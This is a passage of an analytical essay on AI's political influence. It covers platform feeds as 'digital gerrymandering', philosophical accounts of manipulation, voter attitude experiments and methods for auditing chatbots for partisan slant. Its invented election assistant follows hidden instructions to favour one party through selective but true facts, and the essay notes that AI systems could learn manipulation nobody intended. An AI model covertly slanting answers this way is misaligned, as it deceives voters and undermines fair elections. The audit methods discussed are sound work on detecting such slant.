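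The argument is that elections discipline a government only if its challengers can win. Insiders who control the terms of an election can prevent that, so they shouldn't control them, however well they govern. As Kang (2007) notes, Issacharoff argued on this basis that the US Supreme Court should strike down any redistricting by elected officials as unconstitutional, even if the map was fair.

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain extended the comparison to platforms, calling it "digital gerrymandering". In The New Republic's *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, he used the example of Facebook's experiment during the 2010 US elections. Users saw a graphic with a link to polling places, a button to announce that they had voted, and photographs of friends who had already pressed it. Quartz's *Five subtle ways Facebook could influence the US presidential election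 this fall* puts the effect at 340,000 extra voters from reminders to 60 million users. Facebook could have sent the reminders only to one party's supporters. If it had reminded 30 million of them and they had responded at the same rate, that party would have gained about 170,000 voters without anyone seeing a false or unpleasant message.

An operator who tilts an election resembles a party that draws its own districts in that voters can't easily use the election to punish whoever controls its terms. But a district map is a public document that opponents can study and challenge in court, while an operator can change a feed within hours without telling anyone. The map is worse in other ways. It turns the same votes into different seats, whereas a feed has to change what voters think or whether they turn out. People can also leave a platform more easily than they can leave their district.

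The greatest difference is that the party is competing in the election and the platform usually isn't. The comparison is therefore weak for the invented company at first, when it hadn't noticed the side effect of its ranking. WBUR (2014) quotes a definition of digital gerrymandering as a site distributing information to serve "its own ideological agenda", and the company had no such agenda. *Digital Gerrymandering, Computational Propaganda and the Electronic Electoral Advantage* (Masters of Media, 2017) quotes a second definition, which it calls vague, covering any intermediary that selects information for its own agenda rather than for its users. That could include every feed designed to sell advertising. The comparison becomes much stronger if the company comes to depend on the winner. If B takes office, protects the company from regulation and benefits from the same ranking at the next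 election, their arrangement closely resembles a lockup.

Instrumentalists have their easiest reply here, because competition is valuable largely for what it produces. They can also point out that tilting a contest may make it more competitive. If Party A had governed for twenty years and usually won by twenty points, moving votes to Party B would give A's leaders a reason to worry about losing office. Someone who valued only close elections would have to welcome this. But a fair contest may be lopsided, and deciding when a party has won too often is the voters' job, not the operator's. This objection relies on fairness as well as competition. Of Party A's four complaints, the one about competition depends most on long-term results, though a single good government wouldn't refute it.

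### Weak effects on individual voters

The reminders changed the behaviour of fewer than six in every 1,000 people who received them. No recipient could plausibly claim to have been controlled, but the combined effect could decide a close election.

Benn and Lazar distinguish two kinds of objection to "automated influence", the use of AI to analyse people's data and target them with messages or content in order to change their behaviour. An interactional objection says that a particular exchange wrongs a particular person, while a structural objection concerns how all the exchanges together affect the distribution of power, knowledge and resources. Benn and Lazar find the interactional objection weak in most cases. Targeted advertising has little effect on any one person, and even someone who changes their vote loses almost nothing, since one vote is so unlikely to decide an election. They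 also argue that an attempt to manipulate someone is less disrespectful if it will probably fail than if it is sure to work, even when the unlikely attempt happens to succeed.

Taken together, though, such attempts can sway a group by a few percentage points or less, which is sometimes enough to decide an election. Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation, because its effect on each person is a matter of chance, though its effect on the group may not be trivial. They are most troubled that so few people have the means to do it. Even when the influence fails, citizens who suspect that others are under remote control stop arguing with them in good faith. Benn and Lazar compare the situation to a water supply that might be turning people into programmable robots, when only one private company can test the water and it doesn't reliably share its findings.

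Benn and Lazar say that individuals have no free-standing claim to a particular distribution of power, so a society has to decide together which distribution it wants, which makes a quick remedy harder. Kolodny's view is more demanding, since he thinks people do have claims against being made inferior. On either account, a regulator who waits for a user to show personal harm will probably miss the problem. Benn and Lazar also point out that a platform can repair public debate only by taking more control over what people read. When the invented company reduced hostility, it did something useful but also gained power in this way.

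### Newspapers and donors

Newspaper owners and rich donors also have unequal influence, and most democracies allow at least some of it. An objection to the feed that would also forbid every endorsement and donation is probably too broad. The table compares how strongly each objection applies, assuming the newspaper signs its endorsement and the operator hides the feed's slant.

| Objection | Newspaper endorsement | Large donor | Concealed slant in a feed |
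|---|---|---|---|
| No authority (Estlund) | Weak: it offers an argument that readers can reject | Weak if the money only buys advertising | Strong: the operator governs the discussion itself |
| Unequal standing (Kolodny) | Moderate: few people own newspapers | Strong: wealth buys influence that others can't afford | Strong: one company controls what millions see |
| Unchecked power (Pettit) | Moderate: rivals can read it and reply | Depends on spending limits and disclosure | Strong: outsiders can't see what to challenge |
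| Damage to competition (Issacharoff and Pildes) | Weak if newspapers back different parties | Strong if most money goes to those in office | Strong if the platform has no close rival |

By the standard of relational equality, large donations are almost as objectionable as a slanted feed. Some people will see this as a reason to limit donations, and others as a reason to doubt the theory. McGinnis (2016) takes the sceptical side in *Neutral Principles*, arguing that if American legislators could restrict donors because of their disproportionate influence, they could restrict the press and even academics for the same reason. He adds that the US Constitution supplies no baseline for judging when speech has "distorted" politics. A law against "excessive influence" by platforms would be open to both criticisms, because feeds also lack a baseline.

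A rule against concealment is easier to defend. New America's *Political Opportunity* notes that eight Supreme Court Justices supported disclosure of campaign spending in *Citizens United*, the 2010 case that removed limits on independent political spending by corporations. People who disagree about whether a donor should be able to spend a million dollars can still agree that voters should know who spent it. Disclosure helps rivals check an operator and lets voters discount a slant, but it does not make the operator's reach any less unequal.

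Much of what seems sinister about the feed predates AI. Lazar includes critics, brokers and media companies among the intermediaries who have always influenced how people deal with one another. A newspaper owner who quietly drops stories that embarrass B does much the same thing as an operator who demotes them, and dropping stories is closer to what the feed does than publishing a signed endorsement. Donors can also hide by giving through groups that don't name them. So private ownership, secrecy and a stake in the result don't by themselves set AI systems apart.

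A newspaper differs from a feed or chatbot partly because it prints one edition, so a party's supporters can buy it, see how it treats their party and complain. A feed or chatbot may show every user something different, so that nobody outside the company sees all of it. A newspaper is also only one of several outlets, whereas a large platform carries what parties, newspapers and citizens say, and a party that wants to complain about the platform's ranking may need that same ranking to reach its supporters. This second difference is one of degree, and it shrinks where several platforms compete or where one newspaper dominates a town.

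Chatbots raise a problem that donors and editors don't. Lazar argues that a language model can itself exercise power, in the limited sense that it makes decisions its designers can't fully foresee or control. Developers may train a model on written principles that overlap and conflict, leaving much of the interpretation to the model. Its answers could then have a partisan slant that nobody at the company chose or knew about. Kolodny's objection is hard to apply to such a slant, because his concern is with people standing above other people. It does apply as soon as somebody at the company learns of the slant and is free to decide alone whether to correct it.

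## Whether the influence is manipulative or secret

If each party had a friendly platform of the same size, and both platforms secretly slanted their feeds, neither party would have an advantage. Voters could still complain that somebody had steered their choice without giving them reasons. That is a complaint about manipulation, which roughly means influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses, often without that person's knowledge. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition, so what an auditor looks for depends on which one they use.

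Two cases help to compare the definitions. One is the election assistant with hidden instructions to mention Party B's successes first. When a voter asks how B has handled housing in the capital, the assistant truthfully replies that B built 40,000 homes there, but leaves out that rents rose faster there than anywhere else in the country. The other is the platform's re-ranked feed, which affects votes as a side effect.

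### What makes influence manipulative

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, usually happen in the open.

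The housing answer fits this definition. The voter can't see the instructions, and the answer exploits people's tendency to treat a confident reply as complete. If the home page said that the assistant favoured B, the influence would no longer be hidden. The feed fits less well. Few users would notice the new ranking, but the company didn't set out to influence votes, and demoting an insult removes a provocation rather than exploiting it.

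Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that manipulation can be obvious. An estate agent may fill a house with the smell of fresh biscuits, and buyers may know exactly why and still find the house more appealing. He also worries that a definition based on secrecy shifts responsibility to the victims, who are expected to get better at spotting tricks. Susser and colleagues suspect that obvious cases are usually failed attempts to hide something, but that reply doesn't fit well with cases where the tactic works even though people notice it.

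On another account, manipulation bypasses reason. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) reports two readings of this idea from the philosopher Moti Gorin. On the narrow reading, people reason properly if they draw sensible conclusions from the information they have. The voter does this with the 40,000 homes, so the answer hasn't bypassed their reason. On the broad reading, people reason properly only if they respond to the reasons that actually exist, and the voter can't do this because the answer leaves out the rents. An auditor who checks only whether each sentence is true will still approve the answer.

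Applied to feeds, this account counts too much as manipulation. Readers rarely think about why one post appears above another, so every ranking, even a chronological one, bypasses reason to some extent. Klenk points out that people also accept the word of a trustworthy source without conscious deliberation, and nobody calls that manipulation. A more useful test is whether a system exploits bad reasoning. If the company's old feed promoted insults because angry people reacted to them, it exploited bad reasoning more than the new feed does.

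On Klenk's own account, which is based on indifference, influence is manipulative if someone chooses a method because it works and not in order to show people good reasons. Jongepier and Klenk describe a politician who wins office with sound arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it. The voters reason well, yet the politician seems to be using them. On this account, the housing answer would be manipulative even with a label, because the operator picked the fact for its effect on votes. The same answer would not be manipulative if it came from an operator who sincerely thought the fact was the most important one.

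The new feed might also count as manipulative, since the company chose the ranking to reduce hostility, not to give users better reasons. That seems a harsh judgment of a rule against insults. Klenk accepts that his account risks making all generative AI manipulative by definition. In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano objects that manipulators need not be indifferent, because people can manipulate others while wishing that honest reasons would work.

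Klenk offers auditors a usable comparison between what the system produced and what it would have produced if its aim had been to show this user the relevant reasons. With that aim, the system would have mentioned the rents. Somebody still has to decide which reasons are relevant, so auditors still face the problem of choosing a baseline.

Manipulative influence isn't necessarily wrong overall. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation always does some harm, even when it leads people towards their own goals, because they no longer understand why they acted. They accept that a benefit could outweigh this harm, for example if manipulating someone were the only way to save that person's life, but they expect such cases to be rare. A modest fall in hostility is a much smaller benefit than saving a life.

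### Unequal exposure to manipulation

Christiano asks what happens when some citizens are much easier to manipulate than others. He is interested in what he calls objective manipulation, in which somebody sets off a process that takes advantage of flaws in people's reasoning, and either intends or welcomes the result. The process is aimed at many people and may work on only a few. Those few aren't to blame, because they lacked the means to protect themselves. His argument runs:

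1. Citizens should have equal shares of effective political power, unless an unequal division would leave the less powerful with more than they would otherwise have.
2. Equal votes aren't enough for this. People also need informational power, which means being able to work out which party serves their interests and ideals, and being able to get a message to others.
3. Nobody has time to research politics fully, so people build on "free information" that they pick up at school, at work and from friends.
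4. Some people get much better free information than others. In Christiano's simplified model, employers have to follow law and politics to do their jobs, and they mostly talk to one another. Employees follow orders and learn little about politics at work.
5. Employees are therefore easier to sway with frightening or half-true messages. This isn't their fault, since people often can't tell what information they are missing.
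6. Targeted messages take money and expertise, so better-off people pay for most of them. Their interests differ from those of many recipients, for example over redistribution.
7. One group can therefore exploit another's lack of information to advance aims that the other group would reject if it knew more. This violates political equality.

If Christiano is right, a feed's average effect can understate the harm to the users it affects most. Suppose the new ranking moved 1% of users from A to B. It could have moved 1% of every group, or, if a third of users knew little about politics, it could have moved 3% of that third and nobody else. An auditor should therefore break down any shift by education and political knowledge.

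Christiano gives too little evidence for step 5, and he calls the whole argument "extremely speculative". Well-informed people have their own weaknesses, such as being good at explaining away bad news about their party. Step 6 applies better to paid campaigning than to a platform's ranking, which may not serve any particular income group.

AI could also reduce the inequality. A free chatbot that explains a tax plan gives an employee some of what an employer learns at work. But a chatbot with a hidden slant may do the most harm to the same employee, who has fewer other sources to check it against. Christiano suggests requiring platforms to show people a range of opinions, improving schools, strengthening unions and giving workers more say in running their firms. He cites research showing that union members know more about economic issues than other people in the same jobs.

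### Manipulation that nobody intended

Many philosophers think that manipulation requires intention. Jongepier and Klenk cite Marcia Baron's example of a strange apology, in which someone says sorry for manipulating a friend but adds that they hadn't meant to or realised they were doing it. If intention is necessary, people can use software without intentions to manipulate others, but the software itself can't manipulate anyone, and a slant that nobody meant to create can't be manipulation.

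Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) challenges this with an imaginary Instagram engineer who trains an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up showing videos that urge insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns, because admirers and horrified viewers both keep watching. The engineer never wanted this, but the viewers still seem to have grounds for complaint.

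Dropping the requirement of intention without replacing it would count too many influences as manipulation. In another of the Cardiff examples, Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks like his former drinking partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has affected him without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him. The proposed solution is to count a feature of a system as manipulative if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and this tendency partly explains why the feature is there. The videos are in the feed because they keep people watching for longer than they would rationally choose, whereas the effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks like his drinking partner.

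AI influence can be manipulative even if nobody chose a manipulative design. Klenk describes software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically keeps the most effective one, which may be the most misleading. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concludes that without an agreed definition of manipulation and reliable ways to measure it, we can't rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people against their designers' wishes.

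By the Cardiff test, the invented feed doesn't manipulate voters at first, because the reason it moves insults down has nothing to do with the movement from A to B. Suppose instead that the software adjusted itself to keep users online, and put frightening posts about A at the top because they did this best. The fear would then explain the posts' position, so the feed would be manipulative even though nobody at the company had decided to frighten anyone.

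The managers' position also changes once their analyst reports the shift, because they may then keep the rule partly because B is gaining. In that case the votes help explain why they keep it, which they don't if the managers would keep the rule whichever party gained. Christiano's definition would also cover managers who merely welcomed the gain, provided the feed worked by exploiting flaws in users' reasoning. The Cardiff authors hold companies responsible for taking precautions before they release an algorithm, even where the algorithm itself is the manipulator.

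### Three questions for the operator

An operator can test a policy without first defining manipulation, by asking whether it could announce the policy without defeating its purpose. Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only in secret. John Rawls gave publicity a similar role in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where people choose the basic principles of their society knowing that those principles will be public. The operator's question adapts these ideas, since Kant was writing about law and politics and Rawls about a society's basic institutions.

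The test applies to the policy, not to each action under it. A tax office can announce that it makes surprise inspections without publishing the dates, and a platform can say that it demotes insults without listing every phrase its software looks for. The instructions to favour B fail the test because they depend on secrecy.

An operator could pass Kant's publicity test by announcing something vague, such as "better answers". Susser and colleagues argue that telling people they are being manipulated doesn't neutralise the manipulation. People also need to know who is influencing them, how and why. Kant warned that passing the test doesn't make a policy just, since someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide. A dominant platform, for example, could openly favour B and lose few users.

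It also helps to ask whether the operator would accept the same conduct from an opponent, and whether the people affected can discover the influence and undo it.

The three questions can have different answers. Suppose the invented platform's owner supports B. Two months before an election, the company publishes its rule against insults and an estimate of how the rule will affect each party, and it lets users switch back to the old feed.

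- Could the company announce the policy? Yes. It has done so, and insults still move down the feed.
- Would the owner accept the same conduct from an opponent? Probably not. A fair comparison has to reverse the effect as well as the names. The owner should imagine a platform run by a supporter of A, with an equally reasonable rule against unverified rumours that happens to cost B just as many votes. An owner who would call that interference is defending the result and not the rule.
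- Can those affected discover and undo it? Only partly. Users can read the announcement and change their own feeds. Party A can learn about the shift but can't change anyone else's settings, and nobody can take back a vote after the election.

Failing the publicity test should normally be enough to stop a policy, because the operator can't justify it openly to the people it affects. A "no" to the question about opponents suggests that someone other than the owner should decide, perhaps a panel that both parties trust, but it doesn't prove that the rule is bad. The partial answer about undoing the influence is a reason to introduce the rule a year before the election instead of two months before. Passing one test isn't enough to justify a policy. An operator who thinks any tactic is acceptable in politics would accept secret slanting from opponents, and so would pass the test about opponents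 while failing the other two.

### What voters say they accept

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides evidence against a claim operators may make, that users wouldn't mind being influenced without being asked. The evidence comes from experiments with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them and imagined being contacted about it by a campaign with a different position. Each person read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of the contact. In these, either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot gave information and answered questions, leaving the person to decide what to do with the answers, or tried to change the person's opinion with persuasion techniques and arguments adapted to what the person said.

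Participants rated the contact on seven-point scales. The table shows the average difference that persuasion and AI each made, in points.

| Rating | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | AI instead of a human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Wish to avoid such campaigns in future | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
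| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |

Using AI lowered acceptability by about 0.4 SD in both countries. But it made no detectable overall difference to people's willingness to take part, so a campaign that counted only replies would miss the disapproval. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected AI and persuasion together to lower acceptability by more than the sum of their separate effects. They found no sign of this, and in the UK the combined drop was smaller than the sum. AI therefore tended to reduce acceptability more there when outreach only informed people than when it tried to persuade them, which is a problem for anyone planning a neutral election chatbot.

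The persuasive descriptions mentioned special techniques and tailored arguments, so participants may have disliked these methods more than persuasion itself. Everyone also knew who was contacting them and why. The experiments therefore measure reactions to open influence, and can't show how people would react if they discovered a hidden slant.

These results make it harder for an operator to claim that voters would consent if asked. They don't settle what is right, because people can object to harmless things. In a survey of 1,199 Americans reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024), people judged in 53% of responses that even using AI for transcription violated the norms of campaigning. Approval can mislead too, because most users might approve of a slant that helped their party, but they couldn't consent on behalf of the rest. Klenk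 also imagines an AI system that persuades its users that covert influence is legitimate. Their approval couldn't justify the influence, because it would be a result of that influence.

People may also judge influence by whom it helps. The 2026 experiments can't show whether they do, because the campaign always disagreed with the participant. Jungherr and colleagues came closer to testing this in an earlier experiment with 4,451 Republicans, Democrats and independents. Some participants read about deceptive uses of AI by Republican candidates, some read about the same conduct by Democratic candidates, and a control group read nothing. Partisans who read about their own party were more likely than the control group to think the conduct violated norms, but they didn't rate the party any lower.

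Opponents and independents didn't lower their ratings either, so loyalty may not explain the result. Opponents may already have rated the party about as low as they could, or people may not base their view of a party on how it campaigns. The experiment suggests that parties have little to fear from voters if they use AI deceptively, but it didn't test whether voters would forgive a platform that secretly helped their side. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, reading about parties' deceptive use of AI made participants more hostile to the technology. Of those who read about it, 38% supported an immediate halt to developing and using powerful AI, compared with 29% of the control group.

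## Testing chatbot answers for partisan slant

Auditors usually have to infer a chatbot's slant from its answers. Most can't read the system prompt, where they might find an instruction like the invented election assistant's to mention Party B's successes first, and a model can also have a slant that nobody wrote down. The result depends on which questions auditors ask, how they reach the chatbot, how often they repeat each question, who rates the answers, on what scale, and how they define neutral. A party or company that dislikes the result can attack any of these choices, so auditors should publish them before the test.

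### Questions, access and repetition

Some testers give chatbots political questionnaires written for people. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* criticises a study that put dozens of questions into one prompt and restricted the replies so tightly that ChatGPT never declined to give an opinion. Voters don't use chatbots this way. A model that picks "agree" when it is forced to choose may set out both sides when a voter asks about the same issue. In a long list of questions, each answer can also influence the next.

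Records of real use are a better guide. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from a single week. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations, and more often asked where candidates stood. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote in judicial races and ballot measures. An audit should therefore include ordinary factual questions about the main contest and requests for advice about obscure ones, where voters have few other sources of information.

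The auditor can put these questions to the product that voters use or to the model's programming interface (API), which lets software query the model directly. The API makes it easy to ask thousands of questions. But a product adds a system prompt, web search, filters and often a memory of the user's earlier conversations, any of which can change an answer. An API test of the invented assistant's underlying model would leave out the hidden instruction, so the model might pass. API tests help to trace where a slant comes from, but the auditor must test the product itself to see what voters see.

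Chatbots rarely give the same answer twice, so the auditor also has to repeat each question. Suppose the assistant names B first half the time, by chance. An auditor who asked one question on each of four issues would find B first all four times in about one audit in 16, and might report a slant that doesn't exist. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models about each of the 35 US Senate races on each of 18 days. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model, race and day.

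### The judge and the scale

Rating thousands of answers by hand is slow, so auditors often use another language model as the judge, but that model can have its own slant. One check is to swap the party names in an answer and have the judge rate both versions. A fair judge should give them opposite ratings. If the original gets +1, meaning a tilt towards party B, and the swapped version gets −2, the judge's ratings are skewed half a point towards party A, and the original deserves about +1.5. The check works best with invented or little-known facts, because swapping the names can make a well-known fact false, such as by crediting A with homes that B built, and this may affect the rating.

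AI judges also disagree with each other, and the same judge can change its verdict when it rates an answer again. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how chatbots present party positions, used the majority vote of three AI judges. The judges came from different model families than the chatbots under test, because models tend to favour their own writing. When a judge rated the same answer repeatedly for impartiality, its verdicts differed in 1.3% to 9.2% of cases, depending on the judge. The disagreements were mainly about whether an answer had softened a party's language, which is partly a matter of taste. Peters and colleagues didn't check the verdicts against human ones. An auditor whose findings might lead to a fine should make that check, using human raters who support different parties.

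A single scale running from one party to the other suits a two-party race, but it works poorly in Germany, where Peters and colleagues covered seven parties. They instead asked yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it added unsupported claims. An outsider can check these more easily, but a yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish an invented detail from an invented central policy, so the auditor still needs some measure of how serious an error is.

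### Three meanings of neutral

On a scale between two parties, zero should mean neutral, but people mean different things by "neutral". Suppose parties A and B each promise a tax cut and insist it will pay for itself. The country's independent budget office has found that A's plan would add 10 billion a year to government borrowing, while B's would add nothing because B would also close some loopholes. A voter asks the assistant whether the tax cuts will pay for themselves.

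| Standard | The answer it calls for |
|---|---|
| Equal treatment of the parties | One argument for and one against each party's claim, at similar length |
| Fidelity to the evidence | A's cut would add 10 billion a year to borrowing, and B's would add nothing |
| Fidelity to the parties' stated positions | Both parties maintain that their tax cuts will pay for themselves |

A judge looking for equal treatment would probably rate the evidence-based answer as tilted towards B, while one checking whether answers match the evidence would object that the equal answer protects A from an accurate criticism. The answer based on stated positions is correct about both parties but leaves the voter misinformed about one of the tax cuts.

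Companies have chosen different standards. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) note that Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness", while OpenAI mainly pursues "objectivity". They doubt that neutrality between parties always benefits the public, and cite research that found training models to be truthful gave the models a left-leaning bias. Defenders of equal treatment can reply that putting truthfulness ahead of neutrality lets the developer decide what counts as true, including on questions where experts disagree.

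The right standard depends on the question. If a voter asks where A stands on rents, the answer should match what A has said. If the voter asks whether rents have risen, it should match the evidence. If someone wants help writing a speech for A's housing plan, the assistant should help as much as it would with a speech for B's. Requests for voting advice are the hardest to judge because they mix facts with values. For these, an auditor might use Stray's baseline and ask whether supporters of both parties approve of the answer about equally. The auditor should assign a standard to each question in advance and report the results for each standard separately, because an average across standards has no clear meaning.

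### The Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory

Researchers at Princeton University avoided part of this problem by comparing ChatGPT's political answers with memory on to a baseline from the same person's account with memory off. Memory lets ChatGPT use a person's earlier conversations to tailor later answers, even if the person never asked it to remember anything. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes the test, which covered the last four days before the US midterm elections, from 31 October to 3 November 2026.

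The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants first reported their party, ideology, feelings about both parties and voting intention. The researchers did not give ChatGPT this information, though it may have inferred some of it from past conversations. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts. Political scientists had selected the questions, which covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. One question asked which Senate candidate in Texas would be best for a voter worried mainly about the cost of living.

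The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received the four answers together in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

Asking twice in each setting lets the researchers remove random variation. In the invented example below, half the answers with memory off are rated 0 and half are rated +1. In the middle column, memory changes nothing, and in the last column, it moves every answer one point towards the Republican side.

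| | Memory has no effect | Memory adds one point |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings with memory off | 0 or +1 | 0 or +1 |
| Ratings with memory on | 0 or +1 | +1 or +2 |
| Average gap between one answer with memory and one without | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average gap between two answers in the same setting | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap left after subtraction | 0 | 0.5 |

An auditor who asked once with memory and once without would find an average gap of half a point even if memory had no effect. Subtracting the gap between repeated answers brings this to zero. In the last column, half a point remains after the subtraction, so memory must be affecting the answers, but this understates the true shift of one point. The measure also ignores direction. It would be positive if memory moved half the users to the left and half to the right, or if it only made the answers more erratic.

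In the real data, an answer with memory differed from one without by 0.12 SD more than two answers without memory differed from each other. This is about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, and chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 such audits. Memory also moved answers 0.10 SD towards the user's own party on average, a result that was less certain but still unlikely to be due to chance.

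The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. An auditor who searched only for endorsements would have missed nearly all of the effect. The effect seems to come from what the answers emphasise, because the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Tameez (2026) reports in Nieman Lab that answers with memory on were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

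Individual answers could change much more than the average. When a Michigan Democrat whose main concern was protecting democracy asked for advice, ChatGPT's answer was rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the answer was rated −3. For an Ohio Republican who cared most about prescription drug costs, the answer was rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. This shift towards the user's party made the answer less one-sided, because 0 is the middle of the scale.

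The comparison also removes any error the judges make equally in both settings. If both judges rated every answer half a point too far towards the Republicans, the error would disappear when the researchers subtracted one setting's ratings from the other's. For the same reason, the memory effect doesn't measure whether ChatGPT leans towards a party with memory off. Even then, models can often still see a user's full name and approximate location.

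The results are preliminary. They cover one chatbot, ChatGPT, and 160 people who agreed to install an extension and asked mostly about prominent contests. An NPR report from the same week, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), found chatbots recommending candidates, so ChatGPT's tendency not to recommend candidates may not extend to other products or wordings.

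Auditors of other systems should still break down their results by users' party. If an assistant tilts towards A for A's supporters and equally towards B for B's, and the two groups are the same size, the average tilt is zero and a test with anonymous accounts will find no tilt. Neither party gains an advantage, but each party's supporters hear a little less of the case for switching, which matters if elections are supposed to let challengers win votes from the party in power.

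### Slant from the choice of sources

The Princeton comparison can also miss a slanted source if ChatGPT cites it with and without memory. Chatbots with web search depend on the pages they find, and campaigns have begun to supply those pages. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes a test in which NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races. In 19 answers, about half the total, ChatGPT cited a network of websites that resemble local newspapers and promote Democratic candidates. When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan." Its source was the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites.

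The problem extends beyond ChatGPT. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, examined 168 election answers from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site posing as local news, but only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it has an interest in the finding, though anyone can check a citation.

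Such an answer can favour McCann even if nobody at OpenAI favoured him and each sentence accurately summarises the page it cites. A test of fidelity to the evidence therefore has to cover both how the chatbot selects evidence and how it summarises it.

Sources also vary widely between chatbots. Miyazaki and Thompson found that most pairs of models, asked the same question on the same day, shared less than 10% of their sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to candidates' own campaign sites. Claude hardly ever cited either. Over half of its citations were to news, and it also often cited Wikipedia and polls. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for candidates' positions in only 6%. These differences are not partisan in themselves, but heavy use of campaign sites may help the candidate with the better website, and heavy use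 of polls may help whoever is ahead. An auditor should save every cited page, find out who runs it, and count how often each party's material appears.

### When the evidence is missing or unclear

Peters and colleagues gave the models evidence to work from, so they could test how the models used evidence separately from how they chose sources. They took official statements of party positions from voting guides for the 2025 German and Dutch elections and asked Qwen3.6 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 where each party stood on an issue. They then removed the relevant passage, made it vague, added one that contradicted it, surrounded it with irrelevant text, or replaced it with an opposing party's position. A good answer had to represent the passage accurately, add no praise or criticism, and be no more certain than the passage justified.

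The models met 97% of the criteria in the German test when the evidence was clear. Burying or replacing the passage that contained the evidence barely changed the score, but it fell to 86% when the passage was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when two passages conflicted. The impartiality score was still 98% overall, so an auditor who checked only for biased language would have approved answers that stated a party's position with false confidence.

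When the passage was missing, GPT always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen noted the lack of evidence but often answered from their training. About 93% of these answers from Claude and 79% from Qwen matched the party's real position. A voter might find them more useful than a refusal, but parties change their positions after a model's training ends, and the model may be more accurate for some parties than for others. Without the passage, Qwen scored 28 percentage points lower for the German party Die Linke than for the other parties.

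The models also softened what parties had said, most noticeably for the AfD, on the far right, and Die Linke, on the left. GPT did this less when the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", so the name seems to have affected the answer. A softened summary could help a radical party by making it sound moderate, or hurt it by hiding what sets it apart. However, the researchers had rewritten the original statements in a standard form that intensified the language, so a model that toned it down may sometimes have moved closer to the party's own words.

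*Polistemics* can identify the step at which an answer fails, but it was limited to single questions with prepared evidence, sent through an API without the searches and memory that affected answers in the other studies. An auditor of the invented assistant could use both kinds of test, first asking voters to put questions to the live product and then giving the model fixed evidence to find out why its answers are slanted.

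### What a company's own test can show

Anthropic's test sends a model pairs of requests that mirror each other. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives an example in which the model is asked to argue that the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then to argue that the law weakens healthcare. A grader checks whether both answers are equally detailed and engaged. The test also measures how well the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* explains that the company built the pairs by combining common tasks with political topics. Anthropic published the method so that others could use it.

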